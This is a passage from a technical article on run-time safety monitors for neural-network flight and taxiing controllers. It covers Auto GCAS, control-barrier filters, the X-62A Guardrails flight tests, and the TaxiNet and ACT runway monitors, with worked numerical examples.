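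*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 50 + 125 = 175 metres,

where *v* is the rate of descent, *t* the delay and *a* the net upward acceleration. At 200 metres per second the answer is 600 metres. A fixed minimum height would not work for both cases: 175 metres is too late for the faster descent, and 600 metres would interrupt a lot of harmless low flying.

The simplest monitor of this kind is the usual switch to a fallback, with the safe set as its limit:

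*u*_act = *u*_des, if the next state *x*⁺ is in the safe set; *u*_b(*x*), otherwise.

Here *u*_des is the command from the network or pilot, *u*_b(*x*) is the backup manoeuvre's command in the current state *x*, and *u*_act is the command that reaches the aircraft. If the monitor runs 50 times a second, the jet in the example descends 2 metres per step. At 176 metres, another step would take it to 174, so the monitor starts the recovery.

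Over real terrain, no simple formula describes the safe set. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state, many times a second, and check whether the simulated path breaks a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, write this test as

*h*_I(*x*) = min { *h*_b(φ_b(*T*, *x*)), min over 0 ≤ θ ≤ *T* of *h*(φ_b(θ, *x*)) }.

The term φ_b(θ, *x*) is the predicted state of the aircraft θ seconds into the backup manoeuvre. The function *h* gives the margin to the nearest limit, such as the height above a minimum altitude, and is negative once the aircraft has broken the limit. *h*_b checks that after *T* seconds the aircraft has reached a state in which the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. Without that check, a path that stayed clear of the ground for *T* seconds but ended in a dive would pass. As long as *h*_I is not negative,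 the backup manoeuvre can still keep the aircraft safe.

### Auto GCAS and its record

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a switch of this kind and contains no neural network. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it over nearly three decades, and it entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It is designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after blacking out or losing track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents account for 26 per cent of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

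The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had fallen at an average of more than 270 metres per second, and at that rate the formula above gives a trigger height of over a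 kilometre.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, the same figures Hobbs and Li gave in 2023. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated them as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count has not changed in three years, so it may be out of date. It also leaves out an F-22 and its pilot, whom the system saved in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

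These saves are unusually direct evidence that a monitor works, because Auto GCAS acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, when a crash is very likely. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a much larger figure, crediting the system with the ability to prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this type, but this describes the system's capability rather than its record.

Acting so late also keeps false alarms down. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) sets a strict standard for an intervention that does not annoy the pilot. The recovery must use the strongest command the aircraft permits, and the lowest point of its path must just touch the edge of a predefined keep-out zone. If the path stays higher, the monitor acted too soon. In the example above, a trigger at 250 metres would be a nuisance by this standard because it would leave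 75 metres to spare. Any safety margin therefore has to be part of the keep-out zone, since the manoeuvre leaves none.

### Changing the command as little as possible

Pilots can accept a complete loss of control for a few seconds if it happens only when they are about to crash. A network that flies close to its limits for long periods, for example in formation with another aircraft, would lose control to a switch again and again. A filter avoids this by making the smallest change to the command that keeps the aircraft safe:

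*u*_act = the command *u* that minimises ‖*u*_des − *u*‖², subject to BC*ᵢ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ 0 for every limit *i*.

Each BC*ᵢ* is a barrier constraint, which engineers derive from a control barrier function *h*. This function is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The constraint is

*dh*/*dt* + α(*h*) ≥ 0,

where *dh*/*dt* is the rate at which the margin changes under the command *u*, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* is zero. The aircraft may use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, but it has to slow down as the margin shrinks, and at the edge the margin may not shrink at all.

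The descending jet shows the effect. Without the half-second delay, its margin at height *z* is *h* = *z* − *v*² / (2 × 40). If *u* is the net upward acceleration, the margin changes at the rate −*v* + *v* × *u* / 40. With α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the constraint becomes

*u* ≥ 40 × (1 − 0.5*h* / *v*).

For a descent at 100 metres per second, this gives:

| Height (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Minimum upward acceleration (m/s²) |
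|---|---|---|
| 325 | 200 | 0 |
| 225 | 100 | 20 |
| 125 | 0 | 40 |

If the network commands a continued steady descent, the filter begins to pull the nose up gently just below 325 metres, whereas a switch would not act until 125 metres and would then pull up as hard as possible. α determines how much earlier the filter starts. If the network is already pulling up at 25 metres per second squared when the jet passes 225 metres, the filter leaves the command unchanged.

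### A hazard analysis of a neural wingman

AFRL researchers planned to put such a filter around a neural network on a full-size aircraft. Before building the system, they looked for ways it could cause an accident. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash". The network learns by trial and error in simulation to bring a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The wingman would be either a Learjet or the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and fly under experimental controllers. Either would carry a safety pilot.

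The network sends commands for pitch, roll, speed and yaw to the run-time assurance filter. If these would take the wingman too close to the lead or out of the permitted airspace, the filter replaces them with the closest safe commands. The filter then sends the result to a control selector, which normally passes it to the aircraft.

An envelope protection monitor runs in parallel with the filter for collisions and boundaries. It may check the angle of attack, sideslip, acceleration, airspeed and control-surface movements, but it does not help avoid the lead aircraft. If the aircraft violates a limit, the monitor signals the control selector to switch from the filtered command to the safety pilot's. The safety pilot can also trigger this switch at any time, as a backup to both the filter and the monitor.

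The analysis uses Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts work out what would happen if each signal between these parts were wrong, missing, early, late or of the wrong duration. This can reveal accidents in which every component works as its designers intended.

One such case can arise when the crew turn the filter off, then turn it back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead or outside the boundary. The filter may then find no safe command, because it is designed on the assumption that the aircraft starts inside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the cockpit interface to check for this and warn the crew before they reactivate the filter. The interface must also check at the start of a test and when the crew enter a new boundary in flight, because the same problem could arise then.

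Wrong measurements are harder to catch. The network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive position reports from the same aircraft systems, so one faulty sensor can give all three a wrong position. The filter would then calculate a command that is safe for the reported position but may be unsafe for the actual one. The proposed defences are plausibility checks on each report and a safety pilot, whose view out of the window is the only information in the design that does not come through the aircraft's sensors.

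Some of the hazards are ordinary engineering mistakes. The filter might send a speed in feet per second to a selector that reads it as knots, which would make the aircraft fly 69 per cent too fast. A correct command might arrive too late because a calculation overran its time slot or two computers' clocks drifted apart. If the network sends nothing, the filter should work from the network's last command. If the filter sends nothing, the selector should hand control to the pilot.

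The layers can also interfere with one another. If the filter avoids the lead aircraft by turning too sharply, the envelope monitor will end the test, so the filter has to stay within the monitor's limits, with some room for sensor noise. The filter also doesn't account for the lead's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, so an escape path it calculates to be safe could pass through the wake and cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues leave this hazard to the safety pilot.

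The analysis gives no probabilities, and its requirements don't specify how many missed detections and false alarms are acceptable. Many of the requirements end with the safety pilot taking over, but the analysis also lists the possibility that the pilot is distracted, has lost sight of the lead aircraft or has blacked out. An uncrewed aircraft would need another fallback wherever the requirements call for the pilot to take over.

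In Have Raider, an earlier test on the X-62A in 2015, a conventional controller flew the formation manoeuvre while an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions only recorded when it would have acted. This safer method lets engineers count a monitor's false alarms before they give it control of an aircraft.

### The X-62A in the air

Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In September 2023, one flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the safety pilots on board did not have to take over during the dogfights. This is better evidence about the agents than about the monitors, because a monitor is really tested only when a command is dangerous.

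In September 2024, a team tested a monitor on the same aircraft with commands that were dangerous on purpose. Singletary and colleagues had a human pilot play the part of the unsafe controller, in 14 tests over five flights. They believe it was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, does not search for the smallest change to a command. That search requires the monitor to calculate how the margin responds to small changes in each part of the aircraft's state, which is slow for an aircraft model with many variables. Guardrails instead mixes the pilot's command *k*_d with the command *k*_b of a backup manoeuvre:

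*u* = (1 − λ) × *k*_d + λ × *k*_b, with λ = exp(−β × max{0, *h*_I}).

The margin *h*_I comes from the simulated backup path, and the constant β sets how early the backup begins to take over. The backup has 5 per cent of the control when β × *h*_I is 3, 37 per cent when it is 1, and all of it when the margin is zero.

The backup is a level turn through 180 degrees, which can keep the aircraft away from a boundary, a minimum altitude and a maximum altitude at once. The radius of the turn is *V*² / (*g* × tan φ), where *V* is the airspeed and φ is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft flying straight at a boundary must start turning at least that far away.

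In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between these altitudes, and the pilot kept some control throughout. In another test, the pilot flew along an invisible boundary and rolled aggressively towards it for about 25 seconds, while Guardrails kept the aircraft parallel to it. The longest published test combined a boundary, an altitude floor and acceleration limits. The pilot repeatedly tried to break them for ten minutes but did not cross the boundary or the floor.

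Singletary and colleagues report success in every test, but the aircraft exceeded the acceleration limits by fractions of a g. The team enforced these limits by capping the commanded acceleration at 4 g, and the real aircraft slightly overshot the command because its response is more complicated than the model's. The overshoot is harmless at 4 g in an F-16, which can turn at nearly 9 g. If the limit had been close to what the airframe can withstand, the team would have needed a lower cap or a better model.

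When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently as control alternated between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would have reduced the motion but left the pilot with less control. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far above the floor.

The theory puts almost no conditions on the source of the commands, so a network could take the pilot's place, but the flights do not show how well this would work. A network can reverse its commands many times a second, far faster than a pilot can, which might make the bobbing worse.

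Saab announced on 3 November 2026 that it had also flight-tested its own learned agents aboard a fighter, the Gripen E (Kolibowski, 2026, *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E*). These agents make tactical decisions. A collision and flight-envelope monitor could keep the aircraft away from the ground and other aircraft, but it would not detect a bad tactical decision if the resulting flight path was safe.

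### Wrong measurements, wrong models and weak backups

A switch or filter guarantees safety only for the aircraft as modelled in its calculations, which may differ from the real one. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain database, and an error in either one puts the ground in the wrong place in those calculations. In the earlier example, if the monitor's height reading is 50 metres too high, it triggers the recovery at a true height of 125 metres instead of 175, and the jet hits the ground while still descending at 63 metres per second. Raising the trigger by 50 metres would compensate for this error, but pilots would get more false alarms.

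An inaccurate model of the aircraft has a similar effect. If heavy weapons or low airspeed reduce the net upward acceleration from 40 to 30 metres per second squared, the jet needs 217 metres to recover. If it starts recovering at 175 metres, it hits the ground at 50 metres per second. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recommends models that explicitly include the uncertainty. A monitor with such a model must allow for the worst plausible aircraft, so it intervenes earlier than an average aircraft needs.

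The model in Guardrails treats the aircraft as a single point, leaves out wind, and does not calculate changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues cite earlier work on drones and walking robots to argue that simple models can still protect complicated machines. Their flights support this for the limits they tested, although the floor was set thousands of feet above the desert, so a model error would have caused a failed test rather than a crash. Because the model omits changes in airspeed, the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

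The backup also has to work from every state the monitor permits. The Guardrails turn assumes that the aircraft is upright, with less than 90 degrees of bank. To hold its height in a turn at bank angle φ, an aircraft needs an acceleration of g / cos φ. At 75 degrees, the bank angle reached in one test, this is 3.9 g, just below the cap of 4 g. Beyond about 75.5 degrees, a level turn needs more than 4 g, so the aircraft would descend until it had rolled back to a shallower bank.

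Two backups can also conflict. An aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground may climb into another aircraft. Lockheed Martin and the US government have combined Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding mid-air collisions. Guardrails handles several limits by taking the smallest margin among them, but it requires a single manoeuvre that respects them all.

Finally, a backup manoeuvre is also flight software and can have faults. In April 2026, a YFQ-42 combat drone crashed because of a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, as its manufacturer's president explains in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. An autopilot like this would be a poor fallback until it had a flight record, even if it looked simple compared with a neural network.

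## A camera network that steers a taxiing aircraft

An aircraft on a runway can brake to a halt, unlike one in flight, so its fallback is easy to design. Deciding when to brake is harder if a neural network also estimates the aircraft's position, because the monitor then has to detect when that estimate is wrong.

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, uses a neural network to help steer a taxiing aircraft. A camera on the right wing looks forward, and the network estimates the cross-track error and heading error from each image. The cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. ACT (Autonomous Centerline Tracking), which NASA has studied with a Boeing engineer, has the same design.

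Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) allows 2 metres for a system of this kind, and explains that an aircraft close to the centreline is less likely to veer off the side of the runway. It treats obstacles on the runway as a separate problem.

### How a plausible estimate leads off the runway

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) gives a steering law for TaxiNet:

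tan(−0.74 × *p* − 0.44 × *θ*)

Here *p* is the cross-track error and *θ* is the heading error, both positive to the right. If *p* is in metres and *θ* in degrees, the expression in brackets is the angle of the nose wheel in degrees.

Suppose the network always places the aircraft 3 metres too far to the left. When the aircraft is on the centreline, the estimate is −3, so the controller turns the nose wheel 2.2 degrees to the right. The aircraft moves right until the estimate reaches zero, and then rolls straight ahead, 3 metres off the centreline. That is twice Boeing's limit, but the network's output places the aircraft on the centreline and has passed every range and rate check.

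The error is more dangerous if the position estimate stops responding to the aircraft's movement. If a shadow keeps that estimate at −3 metres while the heading estimate stays correct, the aircraft turns right until the two terms cancel, at a heading error of about 5 degrees. At 5 metres per second, it then drifts sideways at 0.44 metres per second and reaches the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway in about 50 seconds.

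Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, found many such failures using the X-Plane flight simulator. They ran more than 4,000 tests of 30 seconds each in daylight, randomly varying the time, the weather and the starting position, which was up to 8 metres from the centreline. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. It passed in 55.2 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When they repeated the failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft passed every time, which showed that the network, not the controller, had caused all the failures.

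Some of the causes were easy to find. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, and it steered the aircraft completely off the runway near an intersection, where the crossing runway interrupted the markings. Its poor results on clear afternoons were harder to explain, since the images were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

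Retraining on more varied images, including extra ones from the difficult parts of the runway, raised the pass rate to 86 per cent and cut the share of tests in which the aircraft left the runway to 0.5 per cent. The aircraft still typically strayed several metres at the intersection. Fremont and colleagues considered a 14 per cent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though they noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

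### The Collins Aerospace monitors

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme paid for a set of monitors around Boeing's system. Engineers at Collins Aerospace developed the design with three research partners, and Cofer (2020) describes it in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Three of the four monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network.

| Monitor (Cofer) | What it does | When the system uses it |
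|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's GPS velocity over time to get its position | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or its error is larger; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate | If both other sources are unavailable |
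| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after the system has slowed or stopped the aircraft |

A component called the monitor selector continually selects the position estimate with the highest confidence. A second component, the contingency manager, uses this estimate to choose one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The choice depends on the aircraft's current position and on where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, which the manager predicts from braking data.

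This design monitors the aircraft's position on the runway without needing to check each network output. A wrong estimate causes no alarm if the controller smooths it out, which reduces false alarms.

Such a monitor reacts only once the aircraft begins to stray, so the SLOW command leaves more room to stop the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is rolling at 10 metres per second with a heading error of 5 degrees, and its brakes take half a second to act and then slow it at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 30 metres before stopping and drifts 2.6 metres sideways. At 5 metres per second, it travels less than 9 metres and drifts only 0.8 metres. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. Cofer wanted to avoid unnecessary stops because a stationary aircraft blocks the runway.

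The monitors back one another up because errors accumulate in two of them. If the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 metres per second sideways, the position is wrong by 1.5 metres after 30 seconds, which is the most Boeing allows. A sighting of the centreline removes this error. The inertial monitor's error grows faster. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes the position wrong by 1.5 metres in about 17 seconds. That is plenty of time to stop the aircraft, but too little to taxi the length of a runway.

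Collins used software to generate the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the code meets those specifications. The proofs cover the decision logic, but they cannot show that the GPS velocity is accurate or that the edge detector has found the centreline rather than another painted line.

To test the system, the engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered at 4 p.m., while another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the system can contain a large, persistent error. However, Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or the rates of false alarms and missed detections, so the demonstrations provide little evidence of how reliable the system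 is.

There were also tests on a small aircraft. In one, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the system detected noise or an obstruction in the camera feed and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. In another, it detected an obstacle and steered around it. The system combined tools from Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the contractor SGT, so the results cannot be credited to the Collins monitors alone.

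### How SYSAI finds the edge of the safe region

NASA's researchers instead began by asking under which conditions the network can steer safely. Their tool SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) looks for these conditions in simulation, before the aircraft moves. He, Schumann and Yu (2022) applied it to ACT in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*.

A full simulated run down the runway takes about three minutes. Trying every combination of 20 starting positions, 20 headings and 10 times of day would take 4,000 runs, or 200 hours. SYSAI therefore uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. It fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict how far the aircraft will stray under any given starting conditions. It then picks new conditions near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe runs, simulates them and updates the model. The model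 becomes more detailed near the boundary than elsewhere.

The boundary depends on how far from the centreline the aircraft may stray. In one set of runs with varied starting positions and headings, almost none stayed within 30 feet, around half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50. NASA used 40 feet, or 12.2 metres, for much of its analysis. This is eight times Boeing's tracking requirement, so the aircraft could still have tracked the centreline poorly in a run that NASA counted as safe. Runs that started to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than runs that started to the right, which may be due to the training data, the camera's position or the controller.

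During operation, the monitor can store the boundary as a simple shape such as an ellipse. Suppose the safe starts are those for which

(*p*₀ / 6)² + (*θ*₀ / 12)² ≤ 1,

where *p*₀ is the initial distance from the centreline in metres and *θ*₀ the initial heading error in degrees. A start at 4 metres and 10 degrees gives 0.44 + 0.69 = 1.13, so the monitor rejects it. Separate limits of 6 metres and 12 degrees would have accepted it, although the combination is more dangerous than either error alone.

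### Rules that cover a stretch of time

R2U2, the second part of NASA's system, checks signals while the aircraft taxis. It evaluates rules written in temporal logic, a notation for stating when something is true and for how long. Engineers can use it to write rules that set a persistence time, combine several signals or count events. For example, a rule can allow ACT's heading estimate to leave the range from −10 to 10 degrees for less than two seconds at a time, and no more than three times in 20 seconds.

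He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, list about 30 such rules. One prevents the aircraft from lingering on the right side of the runway while pointing further right. With an invented distance limit of 5 metres, it reads

¬ H₁₀ (*p* > 5 ∧ *θ* > 0).

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and H₁₀ means "at every reading over the past 10 seconds". In words, the aircraft must not spend 10 seconds pointing to the right while more than 5 metres right of the centreline.

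The table below shows selected readings from an invented trace that has one reading per second. The aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second.

| Time (s) | *p* (m) | *θ* (degrees) | Both conditions true? | Time they have held (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | +3 | no | – |
| 1 | 5.1 | +3 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | 5.8 | +3 | yes | 3 |
| 5 | 6.1 | −1 | no | – |
| 6 | 6.0 | +3 | yes | 0 |
| 11 | 7.3 | +3 | yes | 5 |
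| 15 | 8.4 | +3 | yes | 9 |
| 16 | 8.6 | +3 | yes | 10: alarm |

The aircraft is 8.6 metres from the centreline when the alarm comes. At this drift rate it would pass NASA's 40-foot limit about 14 seconds later, and it could stop in only 2.5 seconds by braking at 2 metres per second squared. The trace also shows a weakness in the monitor, because a single heading of −1 degree at second 5 restarts the count and delays the alarm from second 11 to second 16, even though the aircraft barely changes course.

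A more serious problem is that, in ACT, R2U2 takes both *p* and *θ* from the network. If the network places the aircraft 3 metres too far left, *p* settles at zero and the rule never raises an alarm. If the estimate is stuck at −3 metres, the rule treats a drift to the right as a position on the left. The rule can catch a stuck nose wheel or a weak controller, because the network then estimates the drift correctly, but not the network errors that caused all the failures Fremont and colleagues examined.

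Other rules cover part of this gap. One raises an alarm if both outputs stay unchanged for too long, which might reveal a stuck estimate, though slight flicker would hide it. Another limits how fast the outputs may change. R2U2 also checks for regular weaving with a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. NASA's F-15 had no such check when its pilot encountered an oscillation. At the start of a run, R2U2 compares the network's estimates with the initial position from the navigation system, which would reveal a large error at that moment.

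NASA derived some rules directly from the SYSAI results. One rule restricts ACT, which was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m., to the hours between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The 2.30 p.m. limit seems too late, because He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m., and an earlier NASA analysis found a sharp drop after 1 p.m., when the wing's shadow reaches the runway. The time of day is also only a rough guide to the shadow's position, which changes with the season.

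When a rule fails, R2U2 can switch to a fallback, such as dead reckoning (estimating position from speed and direction) or a full stop with a call to a remote operator. A milder option, which He and Schumann add, is to switch to a second network. Of the two networks they tested, one had a small bias on the left of the centreline, and the other made large errors far to the right. R2U2 can use each where it performs better, and another rule keeps it from switching too often. Because the choice depends partly on the position estimate, a large error in that estimate could lead R2U2 to select the wrong network.

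### Camera faults and the warning they give

He, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, tested ACT with simulated camera faults. They varied the brightness and contrast of the images, using low contrast to represent a foggy lens, and ran each test for 1,500 images. In most unsuccessful runs, the aircraft veered left and ended in the grass. The boundary between harmless and dangerous settings was curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would fit it badly.

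They also placed a black square, 10 pixels wide, at different points in the image to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most places it made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it made the aircraft stray much further. The researchers suspect that the network uses the area by the wheel to find the centreline.

He, Schumann and Yu turned this result into a monitor. A conventional program finds blocked areas in the image, and R2U2 compares them with SYSAI's map of sensitive areas. It then calculates

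risk = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *wₙoₙ*,

where *oᵢ* is 1 if area *i* is blocked and 0 if it is clear, and the weight *wᵢ* is larger where the network is more sensitive. If the risk stays above a limit, R2U2 raises an alarm. Temporal rules filter out brief obstructions and keep darkness from triggering the alarm by itself. A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would often shut the network down for dirt in the sky. In the later version, dirt in a critical area makes R2U2 switch to the second network, which steers less well overall but is less sensitive to dirt.

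This monitor could give an earlier warning than any check on the aircraft's position, because it can detect dirt before the aircraft moves off course. NASA's papers measure how the faults affect ACT, but give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or warning time for the monitors.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* pairs TaxiNet with a failure detector trained on example images. When the detector raises an alarm, a conventional controller steers by GPS. This fallback appreciably reduced the set of starting states from which the aircraft would fail. In another version, the aircraft slows a little at each alarm and eventually stops if the alarms continue. The whole system ran 25 times a second, compared with 33 for TaxiNet alone. Yellow lines on one runway confused TaxiNet, and the detector also did poorly there because no runway in its training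 data had them.

### Moving to another aircraft or runway

The programs themselves would carry over to another airport. SYSAI can test any simulated system, and R2U2 can evaluate any rules written in its notation. Most of the numbers would have to change:

| Part | Another aircraft | Another runway | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted distance from the centreline | redo: width of the landing gear | redo: width of the pavement | keep |
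| Braking data | redo | check: slope and surface | keep |
| Runway map | keep | redo | keep |
| Safe starting region | redo | redo | redo |
| Permitted hours | redo: position of camera and shadow | redo: direction and latitude | redo |
| Map of sensitive image areas | redo | check | redo |
| Pattern of the temporal rules | keep | keep | keep |

The Collins position monitors depend only on the aircraft and the runway, so engineers could retrain the network without changing the monitors. NASA's monitors can respond before the aircraft strays, but, like the monitor for Renault's welds, they rely partly on the measured weaknesses of one network. A new runway also needs new simulations, because the worst errors in the tests by Fremont and colleagues were caused by a single pavement feature, the intersection, and occurred on only one stretch.

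### Why use the network at all?

If a monitor's independent source of position is good enough to correct the network, it could presumably steer the aircraft by itself. TaxiNet's GPS fallback is an especially clear example, because the aircraft fails less often when it steers by GPS. Cofer also asks, much as Fenn and colleagues did, whether monitors and a backup can be easier to verify than the network.

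Cofer makes the network responsible for performance, meaning accurate and efficient taxiing, and the monitors responsible only for safety, which requires much less accuracy. A position source with an error of up to 5 metres cannot hold the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but it can help keep the aircraft on a runway 45 metres wide. If a monitor triggers a stop when the measured distance from the centreline reaches 12 metres, the aircraft is at most 17 metres out, which leaves 5.5 metres for its wheels and for braking.

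This argument is weaker on a narrow taxiway. If the pavement is 23 metres wide and the main wheels are 3 metres either side of the aircraft's centre, the wheels reach the edge when the aircraft is 8.5 metres off the centreline. With a 5-metre error, the monitor would have to stop the aircraft when it appeared to be 3.5 metres off, less an allowance for braking. The monitor would therefore need a reference almost as accurate as the network.

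The monitors also need to work for only a short time, so an inertial estimate that drifts too quickly for a long taxi can still guide the aircraft to a halt. Using several different monitors keeps the system available when one fails, such as when GPS drops out. But if GPS fails and the conventional computer-vision monitor cannot detect the centreline, the aircraft can continue only until the inertial estimate becomes too uncertain, even if the network can still steer. If the network and the computer-vision monitor use the same camera, a dirty lens can disable both.

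NASA's researchers include GPS as an extra signal but don't treat its measurements as verified. Most of their rules check for inconsistencies or for conditions in which the network is known to fail. Corina Pasareanu of Carnegie Mellon University derives conditions on a network's outputs from a mathematical analysis of the whole system and checks them during operation (*Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2024). These conditions don't require a second position source, but they can't catch an error that satisfies them.

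For now, pilots provide the most independent check. Boeing (2025) describes tests of automatic taxiing with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, with pilots on board and largely hands-off. In a planned version for airliners, pilots would constantly monitor the aircraft and its surroundings. Guidance from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes an automatic taxiing system in which the pilots can override the steering at any time. EASA expects the system to reduce their workload, since one pilot could supervise instead of steering. This would make the network useful even though a pilot could do the same job. The pilot still has to keep looking out of the window, because on the 23-metre taxiway, the stuck estimate from the earlier example would put the wheels over the edge in about 19 seconds.

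## Operating conditions and camera images on a drone

When a network misjudges an aircraft's position on a runway, GPS can reveal the error. A drone that uses a network to look for people on the ground usually carries nothing that could reveal the network's errors, so the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a monitor that checks the flight conditions and camera images instead of the network's answers. If these do not resemble the conditions and images for which the engineers trained the network, the monitor rejects the answers.

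DLR developed the monitor in HorizonUAM, a research project on air taxis. In the task described in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), a network searches images from an air taxi's downward-facing camera for people as the aircraft approaches a vertiport, a landing site for air taxis. If the network finds anyone, the aircraft must not land. If it misses a person, the aircraft may land on them. A false detection only makes the aircraft wait or land elsewhere, although an attacker who caused false detections at many vertiports at once could leave it with nowhere to land.

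The network is a small version of YOLOv7, a widely used object detector. DLR trained it on images from its own earlier flights and on a database of aerial photographs for search and rescue. The network draws a box around each person it finds and processes up to 15 images a second on the drone's computer.

### Limits for the aircraft and for the network

DLR wrote down one set of conditions for the aircraft and a narrower one, the operational design domain (ODD), for the network:

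| Condition (Torens and colleagues) | Aircraft | Network | What it changes in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | size of people |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | motion blur |
| Camera angle from vertical | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | perspective |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | four zones on the airfield | background |

The network's limits came from the available training images and engineering judgement. From 80 metres, a person covers a sixteenth as many pixels as from 20 metres, so a network trained on images from low heights may not recognise people from higher up. Training on more images can extend such a limit. In *Filling the Gaps*, Rüter, Maienschein and colleagues (2024) tried to raise a similar detector's height limit from 70 to 103 metres with synthetic training images. Real photographs, shrunk and recombined to look as if they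 were taken from higher up, seemed especially promising.

The lower height limit matters more for landing. Below 20 metres the monitor rejects every result, so the network can check the vertiport before the final descent but not during it. An aircraft descending at 2 metres per second takes ten seconds to cover the last 20 metres, long enough for a person to walk about 14 metres. An air taxi would need a network trained on images from lower heights, or some other way to watch the landing site.

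### How the monitor checks the conditions

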